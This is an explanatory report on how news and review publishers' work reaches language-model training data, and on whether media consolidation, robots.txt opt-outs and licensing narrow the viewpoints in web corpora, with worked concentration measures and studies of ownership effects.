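# Media ownership, publisher opt-outs and the range of viewpoints in AI training data

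## How does the work of news and review publishers reach a language model?

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write by predicting the next word or piece of a word. They learn to do this from text that people have written. News and review publishers supply a significant part of what the models can learn about public affairs and consumer products. Many of these publishers share owners, many refuse to let AI companies collect their pages, and some sell access to them. Any of this could narrow the range of viewpoints that models pick up. Whether it does depends on what happens to a page between publication and training.

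This section uses two imaginary pages as examples: a regional newspaper's report on a city council vote to allow a housing estate, and a vacuum cleaner review on a site that tests household goods.

### From the page to the corpus

The process starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of the pages it finds. Some AI companies run their own crawlers. Developers can also download the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that crawls the web and gives the results away. According to *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), the best current models rely overwhelmingly on crawled text, and researchers who build open models mostly take it from Common Crawl. If a newspaper has a paywall, a crawler without a subscription gets only what other non-subscribers can see, so the archive may hold just the headline and two paragraphs of an article.

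Most of what a crawler saves never reaches a model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of this filtering. It is the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the models, data and code. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases running to the end of 2024. It removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and everything that its software did not recognise as English. That left 38.8 billion documents, about 15% of the total. None of these rules concerns viewpoint. A newspaper's council report would probably pass, the newspaper's Spanish edition would not, and a paywalled stub might be removed for being too short.

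Next comes deduplication, the removal of repeated text, which matters more for newspapers than for almost anyone else. Ettinger and colleagues did it in three passes:

- They deleted exact copies, which made up 67% of the pool and left 12.8 billion documents.
- They deleted near-copies, such as pages on several websites that differ only in their headers and footers. This removed another 23% and left 9.8 billion.
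- They cut long passages that recur across documents, which took out 14% of the remaining text and left 9.7 billion documents.

A syndicated news story is a clear example of a near-copy. If the newspaper's owner runs the council report in thirty sister papers, deduplication reduces those thirty copies to one. Since the team kept the most recently crawled copy from each cluster, the remaining web address may belong to a paper that had no reporter at the meeting. Deduplication therefore removes some of the extra weight that a large chain would otherwise have, but it also makes it harder to count sources later. A rewritten version of the story would survive because it is not a near-copy.

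*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Its team deduplicated each snapshot separately, so a page that the crawler saved in several snapshots can appear several times in the corpus. Several audits of news in training data use FineWeb, so their counts can include the same page more than once.

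### What the quality filters favour

Developers then decide how much of each kind of text to use. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the surviving web pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality tiers. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them on knowledge, reasoning and code, and used the results to shift the web portion heavily towards science and software. Within each topic, a page's quality score determines how often it is used. In one example they give, the bottom 40% of pages is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times.

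The team's classifier learned "quality" from chatbot conversations, instruction data and plain-language answers to questions, so a high score means that a page resembles that kind of writing, not that anyone checked it for accuracy or fairness.

Wettig and colleagues measured how such filters affect different kinds of page. They sorted a cleaned Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens by format and applied two well-known filters. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, and DCLM-fasttext scores them by how closely they resemble a reference set, mostly of conversations with GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model.

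| Format | Share of cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Editorials, long reads, essays and other nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Listicles, including "top 10" lists | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Reviews by users | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Both filters reduce the share of plain news reports, like the one on the council vote, and the share of the category that would hold the newspaper's editorial about the vote grows by two thirds or more. That category also includes memoirs and obituaries, so the figures do not show that opinion journalism doubles, only that a filter with no political purpose can change the balance between reporting and commentary. The vacuum cleaner review is harder to classify because the scheme has no category for professional product tests. A ranking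 of the ten best vacuum cleaners would be a listicle, and a long test of one machine would probably count as nonfiction.

The remaining text goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from Common Crawl. The model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training process compares the prediction with the actual token and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. This step is repeated across the corpus. A single report on a vote barely changes the weights, but a way of describing housing disputes that recurs across thousands of pages changes them much more, so the mix of sources could matter even where no single source does.

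### Post-training and retrieval

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers fix this in post-training, for which Ettinger and colleagues used the three usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it is trained on pairs of answers to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Newspapers contribute little text to these stages, but developers can also use these stages to teach a model whether to take sides on a contested question, how much to hedge and when to decline to answer. A chatbot's opinion about the housing estate may therefore come from the press, from post-training or from both, and a reader cannot tell which from its answers alone.

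Training data also has an end date. The web text in Olmo 3 stops in December 2024, so a model trained on it has no information about a vote held last week. Chatbots address this with retrieval. When a user asks a question, the system searches the web and adds the text of a few pages to the model's input, and the model draws on that text for its answer. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism's *Journalism Zero* (2025) describes products of this type, which summarise news articles so that readers have less need to visit the publisher. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, but it can give one outlet far more influence over a single answer than pretraining would, because the model may be using only three or four articles.

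### How an opt-out works

A publisher that wants no part in training usually says so in robots.txt, a small text file on its website. Two lines are enough to refuse one crawler:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler, here the one OpenAI uses to collect training text, and the second covers every page on the site. Crawlers can ignore the file. Under *RFC 9309*, the 2022 standard for these files, they are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees internet standards, held a workshop on AI opt-outs in September 2024 and reported considerable differences in how AI crawlers treat the file.

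The two lines do not block CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, so the council report can still enter the public archive, where any developer can use it. They also do not cover retrieval. OpenAI runs a separate crawler for ChatGPT's search results, OAI-SearchBot, which sites can block or allow independently. Another program, ChatGPT-User, fetches pages when they are needed to answer a user's question, and OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to it. Until December 2025, OpenAI's documentation indicated that the rules did apply, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

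Google similarly has separate controls for training and for AI answers in search. Its Google-Extended setting lets a site manage the use of its content for training, according to Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*. A newer switch removes a site from the AI answers in Google Search but has no effect on training, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. Maintaining all these settings is a lot of work for a small newspaper. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, recommends thirteen techniques to publishers who want to opt out, including robots.txt, in its *AI preferences and opt-out signals*.

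Opting out of AI training may soon get simpler. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced support for a single training opt-out, and an Anthropic engineer submitted the draft standard for it (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). A site would write `User-Agent: __usage_ai-training` where it now names a crawler, and could refuse training for some pages while allowing it for others. Microsoft will honour the signal from 1 February 2027, and Google plans to do so in early 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have given no date. At Google, the signal will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages, so one refusal will cover both training and some retrieval.

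### Four routes into a model

A publisher's text can reach a model by four routes, and a training opt-out closes only one of them with any reliability.

| Route | How the council report gets in | Does a training opt-out in robots.txt stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open crawl | A crawler saves it from the newspaper's own site | Yes, from then on, if the crawler's operator complies. Copies in older archives remain |
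| Copies on other sites | A sister paper, aggregator or forum user reposts it | No. Each site sets its own rules |
| Licensed feed | The publisher supplies it under contract | No. The contract decides |
| Retrieval | The system fetches it to answer a question | Usually not. Separate rules apply, and some fetches may ignore them |

In a position paper for the 2024 workshop, OpenAI called robots.txt "an incomplete solution" because people quote, review and repost work on sites that its creators do not control. Radsch (2026) notes in *Layered Data, Layered Power* that Meta has trained models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. If a reader pastes the vacuum cleaner review into a public post there, the review site's robots.txt does not affect what Meta does with it.

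Radsch treats licensing as a separate kind of input, governed by contracts that set the permitted uses and terms of access. The contracts vary in what they cover. A publisher can therefore block every crawler and still have its work in the training data because it licensed its archive. Even a publisher that closed all four routes would remove only its own text. Other outlets would still report the vote, and some would paraphrase the first report and repeat its framing.

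### Outlets, owners, viewpoints and reliability

Arguments about media concentration often confuse the number of outlets with the number of owners. Outlets are the newspapers, broadcasters, magazines and review sites that publish under their own names, and owners are the companies, people or states that control them. If a chain buys four of a region's five independent newspapers and closes none, the region still has five newspapers but only two owners. Consolidation is this transfer of outlets to fewer owners.

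Counting newspapers or their owners does not measure viewpoint diversity, which is the range and balance of positions and framings in the text. Five papers under one owner may have editors who disagree, while five separately owned papers may all print the same news agency report. A training corpus presents the same problem, because counting web addresses is easy but establishing what the pages argue is much harder.

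Factual reliability is separate from the range of viewpoints. If ten review sites under one owner all recommend the same vacuum cleaner, the range of opinion is narrow, but the recommendation may still be correct. A developer who drops unreliable sites could end up with a corpus that is more accurate but less varied. Whether that is an improvement depends on which views were removed along with the errors.

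### The chain of claims

The concern about ownership, opt-outs and AI rests on a chain of four claims:

1. Common ownership narrows what outlets publish.
2. Web corpora carry that narrowness over, despite deduplication and the mass of other text around the news.
3. Opt-outs and licences skew the mix further, because the publishers that withhold or sell their text differ from those that leave it open.
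4. Models absorb the result, and it survives post-training well enough to show in their answers.

The full concern depends on all four links, though parts of it could hold without the others. Opt-outs might skew a corpus even if owners never interfered with an editor. They could instead make the corpus less concentrated by owner if the biggest chains were the most likely to block crawlers.

Training data is hard to study because the leading developers do not disclose their full corpora. Companies that release models for download mostly withhold their training data too, which Ettinger and colleagues criticise because it stops researchers from studying the data's effects. Most direct evidence therefore comes from Common Crawl, FineWeb and the few models with published data. These are reasonable stand-ins for the open-crawl route, since commercial developers also depend on crawled text, but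 poor ones for licensed feeds, which a public corpus would not normally include. Outsiders have sometimes had to recreate a corpus to measure it. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, found that its articles made up 1.2% of the data behind GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but the Tow Center notes that the figure comes from a recreated version of the dataset.

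## Does common ownership narrow what outlets publish?

Common ownership often narrows what outlets publish, though the evidence is stronger for what they cover than for which political side they take. New owners who cut costs tend to reduce local reporting, whatever their politics. Some owners also change an outlet's politics, but they seem to be the exception across a whole industry. In economic theory, two outlets with the same owner might even differ more than two competitors would.

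### Who owns the news in 2026

The biggest recent US merger closed on 6 October 2026, when Paramount, the owner of CBS, took over Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN, for $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion with debt. The combined company is called Skydance, and David Ellison runs it with a co-chief executive, according to ABC News' *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* (2026). Twelve state attorneys general had settled with Paramount two weeks earlier, according to *Paramount Skydance reaches antitrust deal with states over Warner Bros. Discovery purchase*, a report by CBS News, one of the newsrooms involved.

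Columbia Journalism Review's *Done and dusted* reports that four of the states wanted Paramount to sell CNN but did not get their way. The states instead got a promise of a five-person board to protect the CNN and CBS newsrooms from the owners. Its members must be working or retired journalists with at least ten years' experience, but two days after the merger Skydance had published nothing on how the board would work, according to The A.V. Club's *Ellison insists CNN will remain independent, just like CBS*. Ellison told CNBC that "corporate stays out of editorial." He has kept separate heads, Mark Thompson at CNN and Bari Weiss at CBS News, according to Katz (2026) in *Mark Thompson Stays Atop CNN as Skydance Keeps Bari Weiss at CBS*.

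Critics doubt this because Ellison installed Weiss, founder of the news and opinion site The Free Press, at CBS after buying the network. William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, told Columbia Journalism Review that *60 Minutes* "has been impaired". Tong also expects job cuts, because the merged company has $78 billion of debt to pay down. A lawyer for Paramount said the merger would make CNN healthier. It is too early to measure the effect or to know whether CNN and CBS News, which now have the same owner, will keep separate editorial lines.

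The ten largest owners already control 75% of local commercial TV newsrooms, according to *Local TV's chokehold makes newspapers look competitive* (Fischer, 2026). Gray Media has 124 newsrooms, Nexstar 107 and Sinclair 70. Nexstar is trying to buy Tegna, another station group, for $6.2 billion, and the Federal Communications Commission approved the deal in March 2026. The combined company would reach 80% of households that watch TV, according to *How US media consolidation endangers press freedom*, by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ).

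Thirteen states are challenging the Tegna deal in court. A federal judge has temporarily blocked it and barred Nexstar's executives from Tegna's board, where the companies had placed three of them without disclosing it, according to Law360's *Nexstar Execs Can't Be On Tegna Board, Judge Clarifies*. An appeals court heard arguments about the injunction on 17 November (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*).

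Terry Heifetz, who produced TV news in Indianapolis around 2000, remembers the city having four viable TV newsrooms, two print newsrooms and some good radio stations. Local News Initiative's *Consolidation City* (2026) calls Indianapolis "Ground Zero" for mergers that shrink local TV newsrooms.

Newspaper closures matter as much as purchases, because when independent papers close, the big chains' share of the remaining titles rises even if the chains buy nothing. Nearly three US papers a week closed over the past year, and 238 counties now have no local news source of their own, according to Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). The number of such counties rose by 26 over the year, the largest increase in at least five years, according to Medill's *Local news deserts skyrocket as newspaper closures escalate, even as startups emerge* (2026). Many of the papers that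 close are independent. Half of the 136 papers that closed over 14 months belonged to owners with five or fewer papers, according to Axios' *Independent newspapers disappear as private investment firms take over* (2025).

Chains have still bought many newspapers. GateHouse's parent company took over Gannett in 2019, creating a group with more than 260 daily papers, and the hedge fund Alden Global Capital bought Tribune Publishing in 2021. Buyers in more recent deals seem more varied. In the first quarter of 2026, 17 buyers, including nonprofits, community groups and chambers of commerce, made 18 purchases, according to GXpress' *The different people, parties becoming news publishers* (2026). The figures come from a broker of newspaper sales, which has an incentive to describe the market as active.

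The Media Reform Coalition, a campaign group, calculated in 2023 that three companies, DMG Media, News UK and Reach, accounted for 90% of Britain's national newspaper circulation. But papers with the same owner can support different parties. Reach publishes both the *Daily Mirror*, which backed Labour at the 2024 general election, and the *Daily Express*, which backed the Conservatives.

### Who owns the review sites

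A few large purchases also reshaped product reviewing. Future, a British publisher that already owned TechRadar, acquired Tom's Guide in 2018 when it bought Purch's consumer sites. In 2021, Dotdash, the web publisher behind The Spruce, paid about $2.7 billion for the magazine company Meredith, whose titles included *Better Homes & Gardens* and *Real Simple*. After that, a shopper who read about a vacuum cleaner on The Spruce and checked *Real Simple* for a second opinion would have gotten both from the same company. The merged company, Dotdash Meredith, renamed itself People Inc. in 2025. Ziff Davis, the owner of PCMag, bought CNET in 2024.

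The best-known counts of these companies come from a search-marketing specialist. Allsopp (2024), in *How 16 Companies are Dominating the World's Google Search Results (2024 Edition)*, tracked 16 companies with at least 588 brands between them. He took 10,000 search phrases, mostly about products, for which sites that earn commission on sales tend to rank. At least one of the 16 companies appeared on the first page of Google's results for 8,574 of them. The four most successful were these:

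| Company | Result pages with at least one of its sites, out of 10,000 | Some of its sites |
|---|---|---|
| Dotdash Meredith | 6,788 | People, Investopedia, Allrecipes |
| Hearst | 5,144 | Good Housekeeping, Cosmopolitan, Men's Health |
| Future | 4,408 | TechRadar, Tom's Guide, PC Gamer |
| Condé Nast | 3,734 | GQ, Glamour, Allure |

These numbers are easy to overinterpret because Allsopp set out to study large networks, which were likely to appear often. A company can also appear on a page without holding many of the places on it. The 16 companies held four or more of the first ten places for only 1,584 phrases, about 16%. Reddit, where ordinary users write the reviews, ranked above every publisher as a single review domain. The counts predate the sale of CNET, so they list it under its former owner, Red Ventures.

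In a larger study, *The State of Content SERPs* (search engine results pages), Allsopp collected the results of 250,000 English-language searches and classified the owners of the 5,000 domains that appeared most often. Some of these domains were content sites, such as blogs, news sites and review sites. When one of these content sites ranked first, a large media company owned it 86.1% of the time and an independent owner 13.9%, even though independent owners had slightly more of the content sites in the sample (1,371 against 1,166).

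"Large media company" is a broad category in Allsopp's data that includes the New York Times Company, Disney and the listed company behind NerdWallet, so the 86.1% figure does not mean that a handful of firms control the results. Allsopp also left out the roughly 64,000 searches in which a less common domain came first, and small owners probably did better in those. The big companies lead partly because their sites have more pages. Their top 20 sites averaged about 549,000 pages each, compared with about 67,000 for the top 20 independents.

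A high search ranking doesn't put extra copies of a page into a training corpus, so the number of pages probably matters more than their ranking for pretraining. Ranking may matter a great deal for retrieval.

### Why one owner could mean more variety, or less

The economist Peter Steiner explained in 1952 why a monopolist might offer more variety than competitors. His paper, *Program Patterns and Preferences, and the Workability of Competition in Radio Broadcasting*, was about radio, but the reasoning also applies to newspapers.

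Suppose a town has two newspapers and 12,000 newspaper readers, and its council has just approved a housing estate. Of those readers, 9,000 want a paper that favours the new housing and 3,000 want one that favours the objectors. Readers ignore a paper that takes the other side, and if both papers take the same side, they split that side's readers equally.

| | Both papers favour housing | One favours housing, one the objectors |
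|---|---|---|
| Two competing owners | 4,500 readers each | 9,000 and 3,000 |
| One owner of both | 9,000 in total | 12,000 in total |

If two papers have different owners, both favour housing and split the 9,000 readers who support it. Neither owner switches sides, because that would cut the paper's readership from 4,500 to 3,000, so the 3,000 objectors have nothing to read. A single owner gains nothing by having both papers compete for the same 9,000 readers, so it gives one to the objectors and reaches all 12,000 people. Separate owners would also serve the objectors if there were enough papers. If four separately owned papers all favoured housing, each would have 2,250 readers, and any of them could gain readers by switching sides.

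The result depends on some convenient assumptions. In *Institutional Structure and Program Choices in Television Markets* (1977), Jack Beebe showed that the result weakens when people will accept a second choice. If 2,000 of the objectors would read a pro-housing paper rather than none, the single owner already has 11,000 readers without offering any variety, and adding a paper for the objectors would gain only 1,000 more.

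Costs matter too, and for local news they are probably the bigger problem. The single owner can run both papers from one newsroom and print the same council report in each. If a second newsroom costs as much as 3,500 readers bring in, the owner would lose money by running it to gain 3,000. The owner in the model cares only about audience, but an owner with strong views on housing might give up 3,000 readers to keep the objectors out of print, and a government that owns a broadcaster may not need an audience at all.

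Steiner's effect shows up in real markets. Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel's *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?* (2001) studied US radio after Congress relaxed ownership limits in 1996 and found that consolidation increased the number of formats relative to the number of stations. Lisa George's *What's Fit to Print* (2007) used reporters' assignments at US daily papers from 1993 to 2004 and found that markets with fewer owners had more variety in the subjects covered.

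Andrew Sweeting's *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning* (2010) found that owners who bought competing music stations made those stations less like each other but more like other companies' stations, so variety across the whole market did not increase.

All three studies are good evidence that owners avoid making their own outlets compete with each other, but they are weak evidence about viewpoints because they are about formats or subjects. A paper that adds a gardening reporter has become more varied in George's sense, even though its view of the housing estate may not have changed.

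### Readers, owners and political slant

*What Drives Media Slant?* (Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, 2010), the best-known study of newspaper politics, found that owners have little effect on a paper's political slant. Gentzkow and Shapiro used the 2005 record of speeches in Congress to identify phrases that one party used much more than the other, such as "death tax" for Republicans and "estate tax" for Democrats. They then counted these phrases in the news text of more than 400 US daily papers and scored each paper on how closely its language resembled either party's.

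They compared the scores with the politics of each paper's potential readers. Papers in Republican areas used more Republican language and those in Democratic areas more Democratic language, roughly as expected if they were trying to maximise sales. Readers' politics accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity accounted for far less. Chains tend to own papers in places with similar politics, and after accounting for this, two papers from the same chain were hardly more alike than two from different chains.

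In *Local News and National Politics* (2019), Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain reached a very different result for television. Sinclair, a station group with a reputation for conservative programming, bought 14 local stations in September 2017. Martin and McCrain used transcripts from 743 stations, covering the months before and after the purchase, to compare the newly bought stations with others in the same markets. News events and local opinion would have affected both groups.

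After Sinclair bought the stations, the share of their airtime given to national politics rose by about three percentage points, or roughly a quarter, and the share given to local politics fell. Their language moved to the right by about one standard deviation, which is large compared with the usual differences between stations. The change seems to have come from the owner rather than from viewer demand. Coverage that viewers wanted should have increased the stations' audiences, but those audiences shrank slightly relative to competitors'.

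Nexstar provided a cruder example of an owner's reach when it kept late-night comedian Jimmy Kimmel's programme off its ABC stations after criticism from the Trump administration, as CPJ notes. One decision at headquarters affected viewers in many cities. In 2018, Sinclair similarly had news anchors at dozens of its stations read the same script about "fake stories" in other media.

There is also some evidence from newspapers. *The Wall Street Journal*'s editorials became more critical of Democrats and of government intervention in the economy after Rupert Murdoch's News Corp bought the paper in 2007, according to Michael Wagner and Timothy Collins in *Does Ownership Matter?* (2014). The editorials were already conservative before the sale, so this was a change of degree.

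### Why the findings differ

The two main studies address different questions, so both can be right. Gentzkow and Shapiro asked how much of the difference among hundreds of newspapers is associated with ownership, while Martin and McCrain asked how one owner affected 14 stations. Suppose an owner controls 5% of outlets and moves each of them by a full standard deviation. That owner explains 0.05 × 0.95, or under 5%, of the variation across the industry. In a national study, ownership would appear to explain very little, but people in areas served by that owner's outlets would still get noticeably different news.

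The kind of owner probably matters as well. Most newspaper chains in 2005 had little reason to annoy local readers over politics, and much of what their papers printed was local. Sinclair supplies its stations with centrally produced segments, which are cheap to run on every station and can carry a political line. Timing could also be part of the explanation, because local papers in 2005 had far more reporters than they do now and needed less material from headquarters.

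Both studies are limited as evidence about training data. Martin and McCrain studied broadcasts from a few months around one purchase, but a web corpus mostly includes what stations put on their websites, which may not follow the broadcasts closely. Gentzkow and Shapiro used newspaper text, but they measured partisan vocabulary, so their method would not detect that a paper had stopped covering the council.

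Studies of investment firms are more useful for understanding that sort of loss. In *Local Journalism under Private Equity Ownership* (2022), Michael Ewens, Arpit Gupta and Sabrina Howell compared US papers that private-equity firms bought with other papers, before and after the purchases. Under private equity, the papers employed fewer reporters and editors, and their coverage shifted away from local government. Fewer people voted in local elections. But the papers' digital circulation rose, and they seemed more likely to survive than similar papers that private equity had not bought.

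The result is harder to judge because it depends on what would have happened to the paper without the purchase. A private-equity firm that runs a thin paper has narrowed the news if the paper would otherwise have been independent and well staffed, but it has preserved some local reporting if the paper would otherwise have closed. With three papers closing a week, closure will often be the realistic alternative.

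This cost-cutting is probably the most dependable way consolidation narrows what outlets publish. Debts or impatient investors can lead to it whatever the owner's opinions, so Tong's remark about the $78 billion deserves as much attention as the worries about Ellison's politics. It also has a lasting effect on training data, because if nobody reports on the council vote, nothing later in the process can replace the missing report.

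### Do review sites with one owner reach the same verdicts?

Many review sites share a source of income, the affiliate commission they earn when a reader follows a link and buys the product. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Janek Bevendorff and colleagues tracked the results for 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo over a year. Only a small share of the product reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most of the pages the search engines returned did. Pages with more affiliate links also tended to have poorer text.

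Common owners spread commercial techniques across their sites. According to Allsopp, Future told investors that "Buy if" and "Don't buy if" boxes in its reviews were increasing affiliate income, and it was adding them to more of its sites. It was also publishing daily answers to the word game Wordle on at least four sites. So one owner's sites can look alike and target the same searches.

None of this shows that they recommend the same products. An affiliate site has a reason to recommend something, perhaps something expensive, but it can link to any shop that pays commission. Independent reviewers who rely on affiliate links have the same incentive. If commissions narrow the range of verdicts, they could do so whoever owns the outlets.

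Research on related questions has produced mixed results. Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz found in *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2006) that three personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend mutual funds from companies that advertised with them, while *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* showed no such pattern. In a later study of wine ratings, *Does Advertising Bias Product Reviews?* (2009), Reuter found at most a very small advantage for advertisers. Stefano DellaVigna and Johannes Hermle looked at ownership rather than advertising in *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?* (2017). They examined more than half a million film reviews and found no consistent bias in News Corp and Time Warner outlets toward films from their owners' studios. That result may not extend to product roundups, whose writers may have less personal reputation to protect than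 film critics do.

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether review sites with the same owner agree about the same products more often than sites with different owners. In theory, common ownership could make rankings more alike, if a company used one laboratory's test results across several titles, or less alike, if it aimed one title at people on a budget and another at people who want the best.

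## How concentrated are the sources in web corpora, and how can it be measured?

The text in a corpus made from Common Crawl is spread very widely across websites. In C4, an older and closely studied corpus, the largest site held less than 1% of the text. Concentration by owner is unknown, because no known audit groups a whole training corpus by owner. This is the main gap in the evidence, since text spread across many websites can still come mostly from a few owners.

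### Four measures and a worked example

Suppose a corpus contains news from 100 outlets, each of which supplies 1% of the text. Analysts could describe its concentration in four ways:

- The top-k share is the combined share of the k largest sources. The top-four share here is 4%.
- The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when every source is the same size, to almost 1, when one source has nearly everything. To find it, line up the sources from smallest to largest and plot the running total of their shares. Equal sources give a straight diagonal. The coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the actual curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. Here it is 0.
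- The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares. Here it is 100 × 0.01², or 0.01. Competition regulators write shares as percentages, which makes their figures 10,000 times larger.
- The effective number of sources is 1 divided by the HHI. It gives the number of equal-sized sources that would produce the same HHI, which here is 100.

Now suppose that one company owns 40 of the outlets, another owns 20, and the other 40 are independent. The text is the same, but the HHI by owner is

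0.40² + 0.20² + (40 × 0.01²) = 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.004 = 0.204

and the effective number of owners is 1 / 0.204, or 4.9. Squaring gives large sources so much weight that the 40 independents, with 40% of the text between them, contribute only 0.004.

Next, suppose that half the text in each chain outlet is shared across its whole chain, and the developer's deduplication keeps one copy of the shared text per chain. The larger chain's 40 units of text fall to 20.5, made up of 20 units that appeared in only one paper and half a unit of shared text. The smaller chain keeps 10.5 units and the independents keep all 40. The total is now 71 units, the chains' shares are 28.9% and 14.8%, and the effective number of owners rises to 8.8.

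If instead there is no deduplication but the largest owner opts out, the second chain has a third of the remaining 60 units, and the effective number rises to 8.2.

| | Top-four share | Gini | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By outlet | 4% | 0 | 0.010 | 100 |
| By owner | 62% | 0.56 | 0.204 | 4.9 |
| By owner, after deduplication | 46% | 0.39 | 0.113 | 8.8 |
| By owner, after the largest opts out | 38% | 0.31 | 0.122 | 8.2 |

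In the last two rows, the corpus is less concentrated after the opt-out than after deduplication by top-four share and Gini, but more concentrated by HHI. HHI gives a different ranking because it depends mostly on the largest owner, who has 29% of the text after deduplication and 33% after the opt-out. An auditor who picked a measure after seeing the results could report either corpus as the less concentrated one.

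The Gini coefficient is probably the least useful of the four measures. It is 0 when two owners each hold half the text, and also 0 when 100 outlets hold equal shares. And because a web corpus has millions of tiny sites, its Gini will be close to 1 however the text is divided among the large news outlets.

More seriously, none of the four measures the range of viewpoints. Deduplication raised the effective number to 8.8 without removing any arguments, since it kept one copy of everything the chains published. The opt-out raised it almost as much by removing 40 newspapers. If those were the only papers that quoted supporters of the housing estate, the corpus became both less concentrated and more one-sided. Conversely, if the two chains merged, the effective number would fall from 4.9 to 2.7, but no page already in the corpus would change.

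The number of owners is a poor guide to how concentrated a news market is. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) measured how traffic to online news divides among owners in 77 countries. It identified 215 owners in Britain and 26 in Türkiye, yet Britain was the more concentrated market: its effective number of owners was 5.3, compared with 7.4 in Türkiye. The BBC alone had 40% of British traffic.

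A publisher's share also depends on whether it is measured against the whole corpus or only the news in it. News articles made up 9% of the cleaned corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted by format, so a chain with 40% of that news would hold only 3.6% of the corpus. The share of the corpus is the right measure of how much the chain affects a model's writing in general, but the share of news is more relevant to what the model learns about council votes, which other kinds of sites rarely cover.

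### What audits of websites found

The first detailed audits were of C4, a dataset Google made from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, ranked the websites in C4 by the amount of text they supplied. Google's patent archive came first, and a second patent site was in the top ten. Wikipedia and news sites such as the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times* and Al Jazeera also ranked high.

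The *Washington Post* published its own list of the sites in C4 in 2023. Half of the ten largest were news outlets. The News/Media Alliance's *AI White Paper with Technical Analysis* (2023) cites this finding in its case for paying publishers.

Even the top ten websites each supplied a very small share of the text, though. The *Washington Post* put the patent archive's share at just under 0.5%, while *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) gives less than 0.05%. Either figure implies low concentration by website. The HHI cannot exceed the largest source's share, so if that share is at most 0.5%, the effective number of websites is at least 200, and probably much higher.

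Developers can make a corpus much more concentrated than this by adding sources by hand. RedPajama, an open corpus from 2023, combined crawled pages with selected collections, and *What's In My Big Data?* found that the scientific preprint server arXiv supplied over 12% of RedPajama's documents. That share alone limits the effective number of sites, counted by document, to at most 69.

Researchers have studied newer corpora mostly by topic, format or political lean, and less by website. Wettig and colleagues considered domains (website addresses such as nytimes.com) too numerous to be a practical way of organising a corpus. Their 200-billion-token sample had about 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 documents each, and 14.7 million with fewer. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024), a study by the chipmaker Nvidia, classified pages from more than 90 Common Crawl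 snapshots and found that homepages, news articles and blogs made up over 65% of the documents. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) sorted the news in FineWeb by political lean and factual rating, which comes closer to measuring viewpoints, but it did not group the news by owner either.

A corpus on a narrower subject can be far more concentrated. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus built from crawls of about 150 German academic domains. Ten domains supplied 36% of the tokens from its ordinary web pages, but only 5% of the documents. Measured by tokens, the effective number of domains is at most 77. Counting only documents would have missed most of this concentration, so audits of news should count tokens as well, especially since a paywalled stub and a 5,000-word investigation each count as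 one document.

### What publishers' own studies found

Publishers have produced the most direct counts of their work in training data. They also want AI companies to pay for that work, so they have a reason to make its share look large.

The News/Media Alliance, a trade group for more than 2,200 news organisations, commissioned a count of page URLs from 16 publications, which it calls a representative sample. The analysts compared Common Crawl with three smaller datasets that developers had curated for training. Two of these, OpenWebText and OpenWebText2, are open imitations of GPT-2's training data, which OpenAI collected from pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts. The last two columns below show the measures above, calculated from the News/Media Alliance's figures.

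| Dataset | The 16 publications' share of all URLs | Largest publication's share of the 16's URLs | Effective number of publications among the 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.02% | 16% | 11.8 |
| C4 | 0.15% | 31% | 6.7 |
| OpenWebText | 1.8% | 67% | 2.1 |
| OpenWebText2 | 1.97% | 62% | 2.4 |

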